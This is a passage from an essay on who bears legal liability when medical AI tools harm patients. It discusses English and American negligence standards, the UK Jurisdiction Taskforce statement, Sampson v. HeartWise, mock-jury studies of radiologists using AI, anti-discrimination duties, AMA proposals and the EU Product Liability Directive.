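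A doctor who never asked how the tool performs is in a weaker position. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, missed two-thirds of cases in the Michigan study, so an expert could tell the court that a competent doctor would not have been reassured by the lack of an alert. The family would still have to show that the doctor's ignorance contributed to the harm. It probably did if the doctor sent the patient home because no alert had sounded, but it made no difference if the doctor never looked at the alerts.

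Three legal scholars, Price, Gerke and Cohen, argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that a doctor who gives standard care is normally safe from liability whatever the AI recommended, while one who follows an unusual recommendation could be liable if it turns out to be wrong. The law would then encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned, which would waste much of its value.

### How England and the United States set the standard

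English courts use a test from a 1957 case, *Bolam*, under which a doctor meets the required standard by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraints. Medical practice varied at the time, and the hospital was not negligent because its doctors had followed an accepted practice. In *Bolitho*, 40 years later, the House of Lords added that the medical opinion supporting a practice must have a logical basis.

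American states have traditionally judged doctors by professional custom too. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence state courts, approved a summary of malpractice law that gives courts more room to find a common practice negligent. This brings the American test closer to the English one, although juries usually decide malpractice trials in America and judges decide them in England.

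The *Bolam* test works best where doctors have established practices, and they have few for new AI tools. If responsible experts disagree about whether to trust a tool, the test may protect a doctor whether or not they used it.

Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor doesn't have to defer to a tool just because it is more accurate than the average doctor. A tool that does better overall may do worse for a minority group, and the legal standard depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. In her view, a duty to use or follow AI arises only if an institution has validated and endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge it. Some of that information should be available before anyone adopts the tool, and some should come with each output.

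Other scholars whom Berz cites expect malpractice law to require the use of diagnostic software once it is demonstrably better than doctors. Berz's condition that the software first be endorsed seems right for individual doctors, who don't have time to run a validation study. It is less convincing for hospitals, which could avoid the duty by never evaluating any software.

### The UK statement on AI harms

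On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, published the final version of its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Henderson Chambers' *Lucy McCormick Co-Authors UKJT Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind courts, but lawyers are likely to cite it because there is so little case law.

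The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to keep using the ordinary negligence tests, with expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary, a professional may be negligent for failing to research an AI system properly, understand its limitations, ensure that someone has tested it enough for the task, or oversee its output. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine and adds that a doctor who doesn't understand a tool well enough will find it hard to argue that they used it with reasonable care. Not asking how a tool performs can therefore count against a doctor in England, but the patient must still prove that this failure led to the harm.

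Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's examples. One is a radiologist who fails to use a reasonably priced system that is "extremely effective" at finding tumours. Another is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions that people couldn't practically review.

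The radiologist example assumes that someone has established how effective the system is. In the comparison of seven lung cancer tools, the best found 78% of cancers and the worst 21%, so a claim that a radiologist should have used AI would depend on which product the hospital could have bought. In the National Health Service (NHS), the hospital usually chooses the product.

NHS trusts, the public bodies that run most English hospitals, therefore carry much of the responsibility. A trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it remains answerable for their care even when it pays someone else to provide part of it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault, though it may be able to recover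 money from the developer afterwards. The developer could also owe the patient a duty directly if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect.

The patient may not be able to prove what the tool did or why. According to Mandagere, when the defendant's own failure caused the gap in evidence, English courts treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. In *Keefe*, the case he cites, a ship's worker had lost hearing and his employer had never measured the noise. A hospital that should have measured a tool's error rate and didn't could be in a similar position. For the same reason, Clyde & Co recommends that a doctor who consults a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, and why they agreed with the answer for that patient.

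A patient harmed by an AI tool's mistake may be unable to get compensation from anyone. If the doctor had good reason to trust the tool, the doctor wasn't negligent and the claim against them fails. The patient could try suing the maker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the act was written for physical goods. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks it might cover a scanner with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the act's definition of a product.

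### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The American case that commentators cite most often is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, from Alabama. It involved software much simpler than today's AI, but it shows how a court may divide responsibility between a software company and the doctors who use its product. The facts below come from the state Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion, as published by Justia.

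Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a local clinic called Isaac Health, which used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. HeartWise said in its brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease.

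In August 2015 the clinic's staff gave Sampson, then 29, up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise's employees typed them into its software, which marked each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. The software marked the ultrasound measurements as normal, but according to one of the clinic's doctors, HeartWise never received the images and nobody interpreted them while Sampson was alive. The same doctor read his electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal. A cardiologist who testified for the family said the recording was too poor to interpret.

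In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, gave him a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks later he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling:

| Claim | HeartWise | Clinic | Two doctors |
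|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Rejected | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| Fraud | May go ahead | Rejected | Not made |

HeartWise defeated the negligence claim partly because, under its licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court held that HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and ensuring its software's rules were accurate. The failures the widow alleged, such as misreading the EKG and not referring her husband to a cardiologist, involved tasks that belonged to the doctors.

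The court based its decision on more than the licence, although *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the outcome to the licence alone. The widow never alleged in her complaint that HeartWise had designed the programme carelessly, and her experts didn't say so. She had also conceded that Alabama's malpractice statute, which governs claims about medical care, didn't apply to HeartWise. A patient who produced evidence that a tool's rules were wrong might do better, even against a company with the same licence.

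The court also let the fraud claim over HeartWise's website go ahead. The family remembered reading the website together before they booked. The court didn't decide whether the website's statements were false or had caused the death, because HeartWise hadn't raised those points in time. Sampson had written "Sister" under "How did you hear about us?" on the clinic's form, and one justice disagreed that there was enough evidence that he had relied on the website.

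The Supreme Court's ruling on the doctors was procedural. They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss the negligence claims against them, so the court held that he shouldn't have. It didn't decide whether they had been careless.

But the testimony suggests that a jury might have asked them about the choice of patient. The family's cardiologist said that HeartWise had built its programme to screen people in their fifties, and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old. He said he did not blame HeartWise. The clinic could have found out which patients the programme was for by asking, without understanding the software.

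### How few cases there are

Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed hundreds of American software lawsuits for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 and found only 51 decisions about physical injuries, few of which involved AI. A commentary on Mondaq says that Britain has no body of case law yet that applies negligence to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers don't know what standard courts will expect of them. It adds that courts take professional bodies' guidance into account, which gives the medical regulators' advice on AI some legal weight.

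Some of the existing cases concern ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a family claimed that the confusing design of a hospital's ordering software delayed the monitoring of a patient's oxygen and that the delay caused brain damage. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software company in 2022. The HeartWise complaint did not include a claim about design.

Prosecutors found that Practice Fusion, which made health record software, had taken money from an opioid manufacturer to create an alert that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Even a doctor who read the alert carefully had no way of knowing who had paid for it.

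Malpractice cases take years, many settle privately, and a patient may never learn that software played a part, so the shortage of court decisions doesn't mean that AI seldom harms patients.

### What mock jurors decide

Because there have been so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to imagine themselves on a jury. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

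Doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care were less likely to be blamed than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave doctors no similar protection. Following an unusual recommendation may therefore be less risky in front of a jury than Price and his co-authors had feared. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in legal systems where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability.

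In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues had more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

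Four of the results for the brain bleed, from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, were:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
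| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's result changed how blameworthy that mistake looked. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

Some of the penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist has more reason to look again at a scan that software has flagged. But the participants read only about a case in which the AI was right and the patient was harmed. They didn't see the many false alarms that radiologists correctly dismiss. At a hospital where 5% of head scans show bleeding, about half of the alarms from software like Aidoc's would be false.

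Participants who learned the error rate were less likely to blame the radiologist. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is perfect, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it isn't. That explains the results when the AI flagged the abnormality. When the AI missed it too, it seems more likely that participants thought the bleed was probably hard to see, because software that is rarely wrong when it reports a scan as clear had also missed it.

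A radiologist can use this defence only if someone has measured the tool's error rate, which gives hospitals another reason to test their tools. But the measurement could also hurt a radiologist who dismissed an alarm, because a jury may be less forgiving if nearly all of the tool's alarms are correct.

Radiologists may still be legally safer with AI despite this penalty, because the software should also help them miss less. Suppose that every missed bleed leads to a trial, that the AI flagged all of them, and that real juries behave like the participants. A radiologist would then lose about 73 of every 100 trials with AI and 56 without it. If the software cut the number of missed bleeds by a quarter, the radiologist would lose slightly fewer trials overall with AI than without it.

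In 2026 Bernstein and his colleagues tested whether the way radiologists use AI affects the verdict. They used the same hypothetical brain bleed, according to Penn State, whose researchers took part. In both versions the AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

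The second look almost eliminated the penalty, even though it didn't help the patient in the story. It would also take time, which hospitals hope to save by buying the software. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second look would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

In all of these experiments, participants read a short description on their own, while real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The differences in results between versions of the description are therefore more informative than the percentages for any one version. The results matter less in England, where no jury would hear the case.

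Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering scans they think are unnecessary whenever the AI disagrees with them. This would raise costs and frighten patients. But some of those scans would find bleeds or tumours that the radiologist had missed.

### The duty to look for biased tools

An American hospital can break the law by using a biased tool even if no patient proves negligence. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a rule the US health department issued in 2024 has required hospitals, medical practices and insurers covered by the act to make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. If a tool does, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

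The department said it would consider an organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A small clinic can therefore do less than a large hospital system, but both have to consider whether a tool might discriminate.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 anti-discrimination rule that concerned gender identity, but left in place the duty to look for biased tools. A year later, ONC still cited the rule as one of its reasons for dropping model cards, which showed hospitals whether a tool used race, sex or age. When the model card requirement ends on December 28, developers will no longer have to disclose this information, but hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find it.

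The duty to search also applies only to tools that use one of these characteristics as an input. The algorithm that estimated patients' medical needs from their healthcare costs didn't use race, so a hospital's careful search could have missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but the hospital would have to compare results between groups of patients to discover the problem.

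### Should developers and hospitals pay instead?

The AMA wants to move liability away from physicians. In October 2026 it published an issue brief that assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. It argued that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when they don't control much of its development and use, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also criticised indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. A hospital that agrees to such a clause could end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

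In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws that would:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data
- make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error

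The AMA's best argument for shifting responsibility away from physicians is that they can't check for some errors. Bettelheim cites the AMA's example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to verify what information the system used. The argument is even stronger when the hospital chose the tool and ordered its staff to use it.

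There is some evidence that the public blames doctors too readily. Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that too much responsibility shifts to doctors because people believe doctors control how AI is used.

The general shield is harder to defend. Nearly every vendor says its product is meant to support a doctor's judgment, so a court would have to decide whether a doctor who accepted the output without thinking had used it "as intended". If the court decided yes, the law would protect the doctors who check least. The patient might also be left with nobody to sue, since HeartWise defeated the negligence claim by pointing to the doctors, who under a shield could point to HeartWise. A shield would be fair to patients only if the same law made the developer or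 the hospital clearly liable.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't see inside them. That fits the AMA's position on developers, but not its proposal to hold hospitals liable for tools they require. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The hospitals' and AdvaMed's positions are about regulation and don't directly address who should compensate an injured patient.

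In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that FDA clearance through the 510(k) route generally doesn't block patients from suing the maker under state law. The patient still has to show that the product was defective, which is difficult when the maker holds the evidence.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive tries to solve this problem of evidence. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who sues the manufacturer must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduced in a later update.

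Once a patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential, but the manufacturer can't refuse simply because the information is secret. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

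Suppose triage software fails to flag a brain bleed. One missed bleed wouldn't show that the software was defective if its maker had disclosed that it misses about 4% of them. The patient's lawyers would want the maker's test results, complaints from other hospitals and a record of the version in use that day. These might show that the software missed far more than 4%, or that the maker knew it did badly on a certain type of scanner. If a hospital had asked for the same documents before buying the software, the maker could have refused.

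The new directive doesn't change how courts judge doctors, because it covers products and not medical services. Each EU country still judges doctors under its own negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. The new directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a client who loses money because an AI tool misled their lawyer or auditor can't claim under it.
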